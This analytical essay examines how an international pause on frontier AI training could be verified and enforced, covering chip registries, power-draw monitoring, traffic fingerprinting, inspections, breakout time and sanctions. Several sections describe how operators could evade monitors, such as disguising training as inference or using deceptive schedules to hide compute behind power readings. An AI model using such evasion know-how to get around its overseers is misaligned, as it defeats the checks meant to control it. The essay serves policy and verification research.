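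If one party controlled all 660,000 chips and ran them together for 90 days, they could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the highest limit in the table, but they are scattered among many buyers. The Chinese government could probably find many of the chips hidden from the US government if it wanted to, because selling them is legal inside China. Owners might be reluctant to declare their chips if doing so could lead American prosecutors to their suppliers, so an agreement may need to promise immunity for chips declared on time.

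Estimates of China's total compute are also rough. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI computing as lower bounds because so little information is public. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and those that Chinese firms rent abroad, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The width of that range is about thirty times the 100,000 chips in the worked example.

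A count of finished chips would also miss the parts for new ones. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that Huawei stockpiled chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) and high-bandwidth memory before export controls took effect. A company with such a stockpile could assemble more chips after the count. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that monitoring begin at the factories that make the dies and memory.

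Older chips have often changed hands, so the records of their first sale may not help locate them. They are slower, but a large enough group is still useful. By Epoch AI's conversions, 400 of Nvidia's A100s, the generation before the H100, equal 126 H100s. Second-hand dealers and repair shops would also need to keep records, since a repaired chip can return to use long after its owner has written it off.

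Companies often rent AI chips instead of owning them. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. Fortune (2025) described a report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the results home. A Malaysian registry could list those chips correctly without showing that a Chinese company was using them. A registry would need to list large customers as well as owners, and inspectors would still have to check what the customers were doing.

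### A stock that keeps growing

If a pause stopped training but not chip production, the number of chips to count would keep growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, world compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a stock of 10 million H100-equivalents would gain about 2.7 million in a 90-day pause and about 6 million in a six-month one. Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That growth is slower than in 2023, but still fast enough to make an old chip registry of little use.

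New chips are easier to count than old ones because they come from few factories, but they can still go missing after they leave. Epoch AI reports that US prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company, with many going on to China. If a registry missed 4% of the chips added during a 90-day pause, about another 100,000 would be untracked, doubling the error in the worked example.

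Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors follow each new chip from the factory until it is installed at a declared site, and that production halt wherever this is impossible. They would also let the parties cap annual production. Only two of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include such a cap.

### What a pause adds to the count

Governments could do much of this without a pause. Researchers can already roughly estimate the world total of AI chips from public records, and a pause would do little to improve that estimate. It could help more with finding undeclared chips and counting chips in countries that publish little.

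The simplest benefit is a common baseline date. If every party reports its stock as of the same day, nobody can move chips from a country that has not yet counted to one that already has. A government could set a census date without stopping any AI development, so this alone is not much of an argument for pausing. But if the pause also stopped chip production and shipments, production, imports and exports would drop out of the balance equation:

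opening stock − retirements = closing stock

Any other change between two counts would mean somebody had made a mistake or moved chips in secret. A pause that covered only training runs would not have this advantage.

A pause also gives governments a stronger reason to insist on full declarations. In an ordinary census, an undeclared data centre might be a paperwork offence. During a pause, rivals would probably assume that its owner was cheating, so a government that wanted them to keep their promise would have reason to find such sites before they did. But owners might respond by hiding chips, since only declared chips would be restricted. Huawei, for example, stockpiled when it saw restrictions coming. The parties could reduce this risk by setting a baseline date earlier than the pause's announcement and using past sales records to reconstruct who held which chips on that date.

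Finally, a pause would let the parties test the records, though six months might be too short. Under the draft agreement, the first register would be due after 120 days and the first update up to 90 days later, or 210 days in all. A six-month pause could therefore end before the parties had two registers to compare, so they would need a faster schedule.

Scher and colleagues propose a timeline for finding and monitoring AI chips. Monitoring would cover groups of chips equivalent to more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100. The smallest groups would take two years. A six-month pause would be long enough for all but this last step. But the first-day target assumes that governments have already been tracking large sites and training staff, and much of the counting would therefore have to begin before the pause.

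## Inspecting data centres and checking what chips are used for

A chip registry would show inspectors where chips are, but not whether they are training a new model or running an existing one. To determine that, inspectors need evidence of the computation, and most ways of getting it reveal something the owner wants to keep secret.

### Accounting for chip time

Under "compute accounting", as Scher and Thiergart describe it, an operator has to explain only enough of its chips' work to show that the remaining unchecked chip time is too little for a banned run. At a site with 10,000 H100s during a 90-day pause, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy about 3,200 chips for the whole period, on the assumptions used above for the chip count. Inspectors would therefore have to account for at least 68% of the site's chip time. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to account for about 97%. The accounting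 is harder in practice because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A job that needs 10²⁵ FLOP on paper may use 1.5 × 10²⁵, and inspectors have to judge whether repeated calculations explain the difference.

Scher and Thiergart's main argument is that giving inspectors access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. An inspector who is allowed to read the code on a chip can tell training from inference without any new device. Better technology would mainly let inspectors learn the same thing with less access.

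*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible evidence into six layers: security features inside chips, devices that tap network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer, fully developed, could check compliance largely by itself, so anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. The layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

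Estimates of what can be verified today differ. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists the split of compute between training and inference among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. They deliberately use worst-case assumptions, including that states will use AI for secret military work and still have to prove that it follows the rules. Governments that opened their code to inspectors, or agreed to a narrower pause, could start verification sooner.

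| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site visits | Entry, serial numbers, cameras, sometimes code | A chip count and, with code, a direct view of the work | Equipment and layout; with code, models and methods | Ready once governments allow entry |
| Power measurements | Readings from a chip or a whole building | A judgement that the chips are training or not | Timing and level of activity | Laboratory tests and simulations |
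| Network taps | Fingerprints of data on a cable | A check that later records match the traffic | Little, if only fingerprints leave | Design stage |
| Limits on links | Slow connections between groups of chips | Groups that cannot easily train together | Network layout | Mostly existing equipment |
| Sampled logs | Randomly chosen job records | Gaps and contradictions | Customers, code and experiments | Operators could start now |
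| Re-running declared work | Model, inputs and settings | A match or a mismatch | Model weights and users' data | Promising for inference, harder for training |
| Checks built into chips | The chip's own record of its activity | A detailed account of its work | Potentially everything on the chip | Years of development |
| Staff interviews | Questions about projects | Inconsistent accounts | Whatever staff know | Ready, but of uncertain value |
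| Protected whistleblowing | Confidential reports | Leads to investigate | Whatever the informant passes on | Ready, but of uncertain value |

### Sending people in

Inspectors at a data centre can count chips, check serial numbers and install cameras, but they also need to see code or records to find out what the chips are computing.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues for the broadest access. Under its "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier companies, question employees, and have read-only access to code, messages, work logs and records of chip use. According to the article, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, so the inspectors would mainly need permission to see the records. AI agents could search them and pass suspicious cases to people. Embedded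 evaluators would have similar access, though they don't usually report to a rival government.

Nobody has tried this between rival states. The logs also belong to the company under inspection, and a government determined to cheat could keep forbidden work out of them. Inspectors would therefore want some evidence from sources the company does not control.

### Measuring power

Power readings are an attractive way to check what chips are used for, because a meter outside the operator's control can take them without exposing any code. In a large training run, chips alternate between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. The cycle repeats about once a second.

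Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated readings from a whole building. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. With a day of readings, it still detected at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise they found. In small-scale tests, that disguise also increased the compute needed for training roughly two to four times. But the method was tested on simulated readings rather than ones from a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can set off the detector.

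Sensors closer to the chips pick up more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 930 five-second samples of the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, and a strengthened detector caught at least 99% of the training in three of them.

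Scher and Thiergart suggested giving inspectors a short period of code access to make power readings harder to fake. Inspectors would confirm that the chips were doing permitted work and record their power signature. Afterwards they would watch only the meter, and return if the readings departed from the baseline. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested the idea on one H200 running a small model. The monitor detected all 188 test episodes in which training alternated with permitted inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

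At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips. The baseline recording of permitted tasks also has to be accurate. If inspectors forget to record a permitted task, the alarm goes off almost constantly while the chip does it, which is a nuisance but easy to notice. But if the operator contaminates the recording, the monitor can miss training without any sign that something is wrong.

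A pause could supply readings from real data centres before and after training stops, which these studies lacked. If inspectors installed meters a few weeks early, they should see the once-a-second rhythm disappear from large sites on the first day of the pause. They would need to visit any site where it continued. Governments could run the same experiment without a pause, but they would have to persuade companies to interrupt expensive training runs.

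### Limiting links and recording traffic

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical instead of trying to detect them. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping chips in small groups with slow outside links, which would require cameras, visits and modified network equipment, but no access to code. A link carrying 10 megabytes a second could send thousands of pages of text every second, but would take more than a day to send one full set of updates for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight. Limits this tight might also block permitted services that handle images or video. These limits would become less reliable as developers learned to train with less communication, so they suit a pause of a few months better than a halt of many years.

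*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that records the traffic between a data centre and the outside world without showing it to inspectors. The device computes a "hash" of the data, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed the data later. The operator keeps the data and gives inspectors only the hashes. Inspectors can choose some hashes at random and require the operator to produce the matching records in a sealed facility. The operator can watch everything the device sends out to confirm that it is only hashes. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

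This device is meant to stop a secretly trained model from being sent out through the monitored cables, but it does not directly stop the training. That is a serious limitation in a short pause, because a model still stored in the building could be used as soon as the pause ended and the monitoring stopped. Inspectors would have to check or wipe the storage before they left.

### Re-running declared work

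Logs help only if inspectors can test whether they are true. One test is to rerun a declared job. The operator supplies the model, inputs and settings to a computer that both sides trust, and the inspectors learn whether the new result matches the old one.

Exact matches are difficult because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant figures, adding 4 to 1,000 twice, rounding each time, gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips add enormous quantities of numbers, in an order that can depend on how busy the server is. *DiFR* (2025), which studies how to check inference despite these differences, finds that results can repeat exactly on fixed hardware and software, but that inspectors will probably still need statistical tests where sites use a mixture of either. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification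 Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes more optimistically that modern inference software gives exactly repeatable results if inspectors know certain settings.

Training is harder to repeat than inference. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact repetition as difficult to deploy in optimised training systems and cryptographic proofs as requiring a lot of computation at scale, and it proposes a more tolerant test for training. A pause that banned training would avoid much of this problem, because most of the AI work left to check would be inference.

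Inspectors need to repeat only a small sample of the recorded work, and the arithmetic is the same as for spot checks of serial numbers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if a site falsified 0.1% of its records, 3,200 checks would expose it with 96% confidence, whether the site has a million records or a billion.

A mismatch could come from cheating, a software error or a stray cosmic ray, as Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Inspections will not deter anyone if operators can blame every mismatch on a fault, but the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every fault as cheating. A pause would let the parties find out how often faults happen in ordinary use, when less depends on the answer than in a long halt.

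### Checks built into chips

Chips could keep a secure record of the computations they run. Baker and colleagues think this would give inspectors the clearest view, but owners might have to replace insecure chips, and a government would have to trust hardware that its rival may have designed. Cankaya doubts that either side could trust the other's processors even after inspecting them.

Scher and Thiergart suggest putting a separate secure processor next to each existing chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. This would avoid redesigning the AI chip, but both governments would still have to trust the extra processor and the case. A short pause beginning soon would have to work without the processor or the case.

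### Asking the staff

People inside a company may know about a breach that no instrument has detected. Inspectors could interview them separately and compare their answers, or offer a confidential channel and protection from retaliation. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in a breach and how loyal those people are.

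The more people know about a breach, the more likely it is that someone will report it. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If five people know, it is about 10%. A large training run needs many engineers and technicians, so whistleblowing is more likely to expose it than a small experiment. But 2% may be far too high in a country where informants face prison, and people's decisions may not be independent, since staff who all believe that their rival is cheating may all keep quiet.

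### No training, or training up to a limit

Power readings are much less useful for checking a limit on training than for checking a ban on all large training, because a limit requires inspectors to measure an amount, whereas a ban is mostly a yes-or-no question. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much undeclared work could be hidden behind a power reading that appears consistent with the declared work. The energy a chip uses per operation varies with the data, the number format and the chip's settings, so inspectors cannot reliably convert energy into operations.

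In tests on Nvidia A100s, a deliberately deceptive schedule hid work equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity. The theoretical upper bound was 116%, which is possible because hidden work can use a faster number format than declared work. Extra restrictions, including re-running the declared work, lowered the bound to 5.9%. But if the same share applied to 10,000 H100s at their peak rate for 90 days, it would be about 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than four times the lowest proposed limit on new runs. Not all of those operations would be useful for training, but the limit would be very hard to enforce with meters.

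A ban is also easier for people to understand and report on than a compute limit. An engineer knows whether her team is training a large model, but may not know how many FLOP the run has used. Under a limit, permitted runs would also produce the same rhythm in power use as forbidden ones.

A complete shutdown would be the easiest rule to check. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could confirm it from the power supply, including any backup generators, but that it would interrupt valuable services. A pause that lets companies keep running existing models is harder to check, because they could hide training among the permitted work. This is a particular problem for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. As *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* explains, much of that training consists of running the model, which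 is permitted on its own. Inspectors would need to know how the results were used, and would probably need logs or code access to find out.

### What repeated inspections catch

Inspectors would probably not have enough staff to examine every site every month. Suppose that there are 100 sites, that two are in breach, and that inspectors choose 20 at random each month. They miss the first offending site with probability 80/100. If they have missed it, they miss the other with probability 79/99. The chance that one round finds at least one breach is therefore

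1 − (80/100) × (79/99) ≈ 0.36,

or 36%. With a fresh random choice every month, the chance of finding a breach within six months is

1 − 0.638⁶ ≈ 0.93.

This assumes that both breaches continue throughout and that an inspector who visits an offending site always recognises the breach. The last column of the table instead assumes a 50% chance of recognising it on each visit.

| Length of pause | Inspection never misses | Inspection misses half the time |
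|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 36% | 19% |
| 3 months | 74% | 47% |
| 6 months | 93% | 72% |
| 12 months | 99.5% | 92% |

A longer pause gives inspectors more chances to find a breach, but better inspections can help as much. Inspectors who never miss a breach are about as likely to find one in six months as inspectors who miss half are in twelve. More inspectors would also help. If they visited 40 sites a month, they would have a 95% chance of finding a breach after three months, with the same total of 120 visits.

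The table is too optimistic if inspectors miss a breach for the same reason every time. If their method cannot detect a particular kind of training, repeating the inspection will not help. A longer pause is then useful only if it gives them time to notice the gap and improve the method. Inspectors could practise by having a cooperative operator run forbidden work at a test site without telling them when.

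Short breaches are harder to catch. If one of the 100 sites breaks the rules for a month and then stops, that month's 20 visits have only a 20% chance of including it, however long the pause is. Sealed meters and stored logs would help, because inspectors could examine what had happened since their last visit. Visiting the sites in turn would cover all 100 in five months, but choosing them at random would prevent operators from knowing that they were safe for a while after a visit.

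### Protecting secrets

Harack and colleagues call the central political difficulty the "transparency-security tradeoff", meaning that the openness a state needs to prove compliance may also make it less secure. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government might come to guard its AI code and model weights as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

One response is to limit the information that leaves the data centre. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified, where a computer could examine confidential records and report only whether they comply. Scher and Thiergart suggest inspectors who live on site and have little contact with their home country. Cankaya would choose inspectors from varied backgrounds so that they could watch one another. All these measures need somebody to guard the equipment, because a rival could tamper with a device so that it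 no longer protects secrets.

AI Frontiers accepts that whole-lab inspection would reveal trade secrets. It argues that the loss would be small, because employees already move between companies and governments can steal much of the rest. That may be true of general research ideas, but complete, legal access to a rival's code is surely more useful than fragments obtained by spying.

What a rival learns from inspections is also a bigger problem in a short pause, because development would resume after a few months and the rival would keep that knowledge. In a halt lasting many years, much of it would go out of date before anyone could use it to race. Governments might therefore allow only power meters, chip counts and limited interviews during a short pause, which would leave them without practice at the more intrusive inspections that a long halt may need.

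### Research that needs few chips

Research that uses little compute is the hardest activity to check. A few people could develop a better training method on a small number of chips, and some of the work might need no AI chips. Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification mainly cover work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Smaller projects can use less power than the sensors' margin of error, and they involve fewer people who might report them.

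Random checks are also less effective against small experiments. An experiment using eight chips for a week would take up about 0.006% of the chip time at a site with 10,000 chips during a 90-day pause. Inspectors who sampled 3,200 equal slices of that chip time at random would have about an 18% chance of including any part of the experiment. They would then have to recognise it as forbidden research, though it might look like routine testing or permitted safety work.

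AI Frontiers suggests checking the largest jobs for capability research, limiting how long AI agents may work unsupervised, and tracking the compute that companies use internally. These measures could restrain a large automated research programme but would do much less to restrain a handful of researchers with a good idea. Even an inspector who read every file might disagree with the company about what the idea was for.

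Hidden research matters more the longer the agreement lasts. The compute needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year, according to the estimate cited in the discussion of chip counts. Even if hidden research sustained that full rate, which is unlikely, it would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1.7 in six months, compared with 243 in five years. Poor checks on small-scale research could therefore be acceptable in a six-month pause, but probably not in a five-year halt.

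## Detecting a breach in time and responding to it

Finding a breach achieves little if the cheat already has what it wanted. Verification deters only when a response can arrive before the breach pays off:

breakout time > time to detect + time to confirm + time to decide and respond

Suppose that inspectors take 30 days to notice a forbidden training run. The parties then take 14 days to rule out a faulty meter or a misunderstanding, and another 21 to agree on a response and carry it out. If the cheat needs 90 days to reach the capability that the agreement is meant to prevent, this 65-day process finishes 25 days early. If better algorithms cut the 90 days to 45, the same process finishes 20 days late.

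### How quickly the margin shrinks

If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, breakout time would halve in under eight months for a cheat with a fixed stock of chips. It would shrink faster if the stock grew. The table assumes that breakout time starts at 90 days and depends only on compute, and that the cheat's stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for the world as a whole.

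| Time since the agreement began | Only algorithms improve | Only chip stocks grow | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| 3 months | 68 days | 71 days | 54 days |
| 6 months | 52 days | 56 days | 32 days |
| 12 months | 30 days | 35 days | 12 days |

If both trends continue, a 65-day response will be too slow within two months. That is close to a worst case, since a pause would stop much of the open research and might stop chip production. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better hardware also lets the same compute fit into smaller buildings, so detection may take longer as breakout gets faster.

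The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers need compute to test their ideas and that few people can currently advance frontier AI. Inspectors can therefore monitor those people and the compute they use, though this gives them less to observe than a large training run would.

In Gan's model, a short pause has an advantage because a leader that keeps its promise is exposed only until its response takes effect or the pause ends, whichever comes first. If only algorithms improve during a six-month pause, and the breakout time is fixed once a breach begins, a breach could succeed only if it began during a period of about twelve days in the fourth month. The leader would respond in time to earlier breaches, and later ones would still be unfinished when the pause ended. If chip stocks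 grew as well, the dangerous period would last nearly three months, which is a good reason to stop chip production too. A halt of many years has no nearby end date to limit the exposure. Gan concludes that a longer agreement needs a response standard that tightens over time, an earlier scheduled restart or some additional safeguard.

Thirty days is also an optimistic figure for detection by random visits alone. In the earlier example of 100 sites, one monthly round of visits had a 36% chance of finding a breach, and each further round raised the chance. But if breakout takes 90 days and confirming and responding take 35, inspectors must find the breach in the first 55 days. If the breach starts just after one round, only one more round falls within that time, so the chance of finding it in time is 36%. Cutting the 35 days to 29 would leave time for a second round and raise the chance to 59%.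 The exact increase depends on the inspection calendar, but faster decisions can partly substitute for extra inspectors.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that if a brief, large breach could win a decisive advantage before others could react, agreements relying only on verification would be "unstable and dangerous". It finds that agreements would be more stable if the chips themselves enforced the rules. Such chips would remove the delay in responding, but they would not be ready for a pause that began soon.

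### Defining a pause by breakout time

A proposal from September 2026 would write breakout time into the agreement. It would set the limit on AI so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least a stated time to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI, which includes systems that could take control from humans or help individuals carry out mass-casualty attacks. The author chose this limit over several other ways to define a pause, including freezing AI at its present level, banning a specified dangerous capability, and capping the chips or training compute that anyone may use.

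AI helps to build its successors, so going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous capability would probably take less time than going from 60% to 80%. A fixed capability limit could therefore permit a model that is harmless in itself but so close to the dangerous capability that a cheater could reach it before anyone noticed. A fixed chip limit has a similar problem, because a cheater can get further with the same chips if it starts from a better model. Under the proposal, the parties could trade one limit against the other, for instance by permitting a stronger model but halving the number of chips anyone may hold.

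The authority in charge would also adjust the limit as circumstances changed. If someone leaked a much more efficient training method, the authority could lower the permitted capability, allow fewer chips or order companies to destroy the weights of their best models. The precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year from a bomb. AI differs in that a better model speeds up work on the next one, whereas enriching half the uranium for a bomb does not make the other half faster to enrich.

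The author wants an estimated breakout time of two to three years, to be reasonably sure that the true figure is at least one year, but thinks that at the current pace AI may be only one or two years from fully automating its own development. Meeting the target would therefore require undoing some AI progress, and the author would destroy the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. This would help only partly, because nobody can recall the open-weight models, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind.

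Breakout time is the right quantity to target, but it is hard to turn into a rule. Nuclear inspectors could estimate Iran's breakout time from its centrifuges and uranium. Nobody has a comparable formula for AI, and the companies with the best evidence would have a strong interest in the answer. The target also suits a long halt better than a short pause, because companies are unlikely to destroy models they expect to use again in six months, though they might agree to lock up the weights under joint seal.

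All of this assumes that the dangerous model does not exist yet. Once it does, a violator would need only a copy of the weights and enough chips to run it. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that inspectors would then also have to monitor inference, and even small clusters that could run such a model. A short pause is much easier to enforce before the model exists.

### Penalties for companies

A country's own authorities would handle most breaches inside its borders, and they can fine a company or withdraw its licence to train or sell models. A fine alone has to be very large to deter cheating. If a company expects a secret lead to be worth $5 billion and puts its chance of being caught at one in four, the fine must be above $20 billion for the expected penalty to exceed the expected gain. Withdrawing the licence may deter the company without such a large fine, because it then cannot sell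 the model it cheated to build.

Neither penalty stops a training run quickly, so officials need the power to order a data centre to shut down within days, before the courts have settled the case. If chips were concentrated in a few monitored sites, as *The Closing Window* envisages, officials would have fewer places to shut down.

Many countries have no such powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that five of nine dedicated AI regulators, including the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, had no enforcement powers. Of 39 absolute prohibitions on particular AI practices, 27 specified no way to detect violations. Most of these are in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or damage to reputations.

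New legal powers can take much longer to create than a short pause would last. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog estimates that an enforceable American rule would take four to six years, because Congress has to pass a law and an agency then has to find money, hire staff and consult the public. That may be too pessimistic for an emergency, and officials can move faster under laws they already have. Still, Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that policymakers will "reach for a flawed version tomorrow" if nobody works out enforcement mechanisms now. He was writing about pacing, and he regards a pause that ends in a worse position as a blunder, but a short pause would need those mechanisms even sooner.

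### Cutting off chips, parts and cloud access

Governments can also cut off a violator's access to hardware. If the violator rents its chips, the cloud provider can end its access the same day. If it owns them, they will keep running after an export ban, which hurts the violator only gradually as replacements and spare parts run short.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates that strict American enforcement against smuggling and remote access, along with an end to sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, would double the gap between American and Chinese compute in 2027, from 6 times to 12. By 2030 the gap could be anywhere from 5 to 17 times, depending on how many chips China makes itself. These effects are large but build up over years, whereas a breakout might take 90 days.

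The United States extended its controls on advanced AI chips to remote use in November 2026, though the rule does not require anyone to pause. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their use changes in this way. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the rule was meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

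"Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s across linked sites. Under the earlier assumptions, that many chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. A customer just below the threshold could therefore exceed the lowest proposed limit on training runs, but would fall well short of 10²⁵ FLOP.

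The bureau filed the rule on 16 November and it took effect three days later, with public comments to follow. But data centres already serving these customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, after which they may "face future export restrictions". That is reasonable for businesses that have to change existing contracts, but a response to a breach that took as long would use up the entire 90-day breakout time in the example.

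Deciding to act can take even longer. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company with the unexplained gap in its chip count, was under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group describes reports that the Commerce Department paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau, and that it delayed for months over adding Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies. The department added the company on 23 November. Better detection would not have helped much, because officials already knew enough to be considering the restriction.

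### Trade measures and Salib's proposal

The usual penalties between states are economic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes starting enforcement with diplomacy and sanctions, but says the success of its measures is hard to predict.

Governments can impose trade measures quickly. On 29 September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its lists, according to Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. Ten days later, China announced its own measures, including licence requirements for some foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths, according to Rao (2025), *China’s Turn to National Security Lawfare*. After Presidents Trump and Xi met that October, each side suspended measures it had announced, as Fenwick's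 *CLE Takeaways* reports, though both kept taking narrower actions against the other's trade.

Ten days is well within the 21 days allowed for a response in the example. But the episode shows that China can retaliate, and Washington might hesitate to start such a dispute over one contested training run. Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to be one reason the United States does not commit fully to strict controls.

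Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib would threaten trade restrictions earlier, to obtain a deal. In October 2026 they proposed that the United States be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage China to accept mutual pacing. Their earlier essay explains that they expect China to refuse permanent second place because a war against a rival with unassailable AI-powered military dominance could mean annihilation. That essay recommended a much friendlier inducement, in which the two countries would jointly back the world's best AI lab.

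The threat of trade restrictions could both persuade China to join a pause and deter it from cheating, but only if Washington lifted any existing restrictions once China had joined. It could then restore them after a breach. If it kept them anyway, China would have little reason to comply.

It is less clear whether pressure would get China to negotiate. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants to keep safety talks separate from economic competition. She cites a warning from a social media account linked to Chinese state television that such talks could become another attempt to contain China. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter export controls strengthen China's drive to develop AI by deepening the dependence behind it. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering,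 and How to Save Them*, complain that the controls also leak. Salib and Goldstein's proposal seems most promising if Beijing already sees some benefit in slowing down and needs help to accept the terms. A threat will tend to confirm any belief in Beijing that the real aim is containment.

### The right to resume

If one party breaks the pause, the fastest response is for the others to restart their own development, which they may do without anyone else's consent. A party that cheats therefore cannot count on months of progress while everyone else stands still. In Gan's model, a leader that restarts before the follower catches up keeps some of its lead, provided it then advances at least as fast as the follower.

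Letting the other parties resume training after a breach addresses their fear of falling behind, but it works badly against the fear of dangerous AI, because the penalty for forbidden training is more of it. It also makes false alarms damaging, since a party tired of the pause could treat an ambiguous meter reading as a breach and use it as an excuse to leave. The agreement could limit this risk by allowing a party to resume only after the breach is confirmed and only for as long as the breach lasted, but each condition adds to the 65 days.

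Ordinary withdrawal is slower. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares notice periods with the time a lagging state would need to acquire chips for a training run at the permitted limit, and cites about four months as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. A four-month notice period would be shorter than those in most of the 86 international agreements that an earlier study examined. It would make little difference in a six-month pause, since a party that wanted to leave could usually wait for the pause to end.

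### What a short pause can test

A short pause could replace the assumed 30, 14 and 21 days with measured times. Courts would rule on whether a shutdown order is valid, and cloud companies would learn how quickly they can cut off a customer without disconnecting a hospital by mistake. The parties would also have to decide, at least provisionally, who runs the control system, what triggers a response and how to settle disputes.

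Governments would probably get most of their practice at responding from small breaches. Some company will file its chip declaration late, move equipment without notice or run a job slightly over the limit. Such cases would show whether governments are willing to penalise their own companies. The parties could also stage a larger breach, in which a cooperative operator runs a forbidden job and officials follow the whole procedure up to the order to shut down.

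If a major power deliberately left the halt, detection would take no time, because its government may simply announce the decision. The country's breakout time would also be shorter than a secret project's, since it could use all its chips openly. Sanctions would take months or years to have an effect, and rivals would be very reluctant to use force against a nuclear-armed state.

A six-month pause would be a poor test of whether penalties could keep a major power from leaving a longer halt. A country that expected to resume AI development in a few months would have little reason to leave early, so its staying would not show that it feared the penalties. It would be far more tempted to leave in the third year of a halt with no end in sight.

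### Enforcement powers that outlast their purpose

Some opponents of a pause object to the powers that enforcement would require. A government with a complete chip registry, inspectors inside every large AI company and the power to shut down data centres could exempt its own military or security services, favour friendly companies or deny AI to political opponents. Critics also fear that an international body strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of a halt, gave that fear substance when he wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

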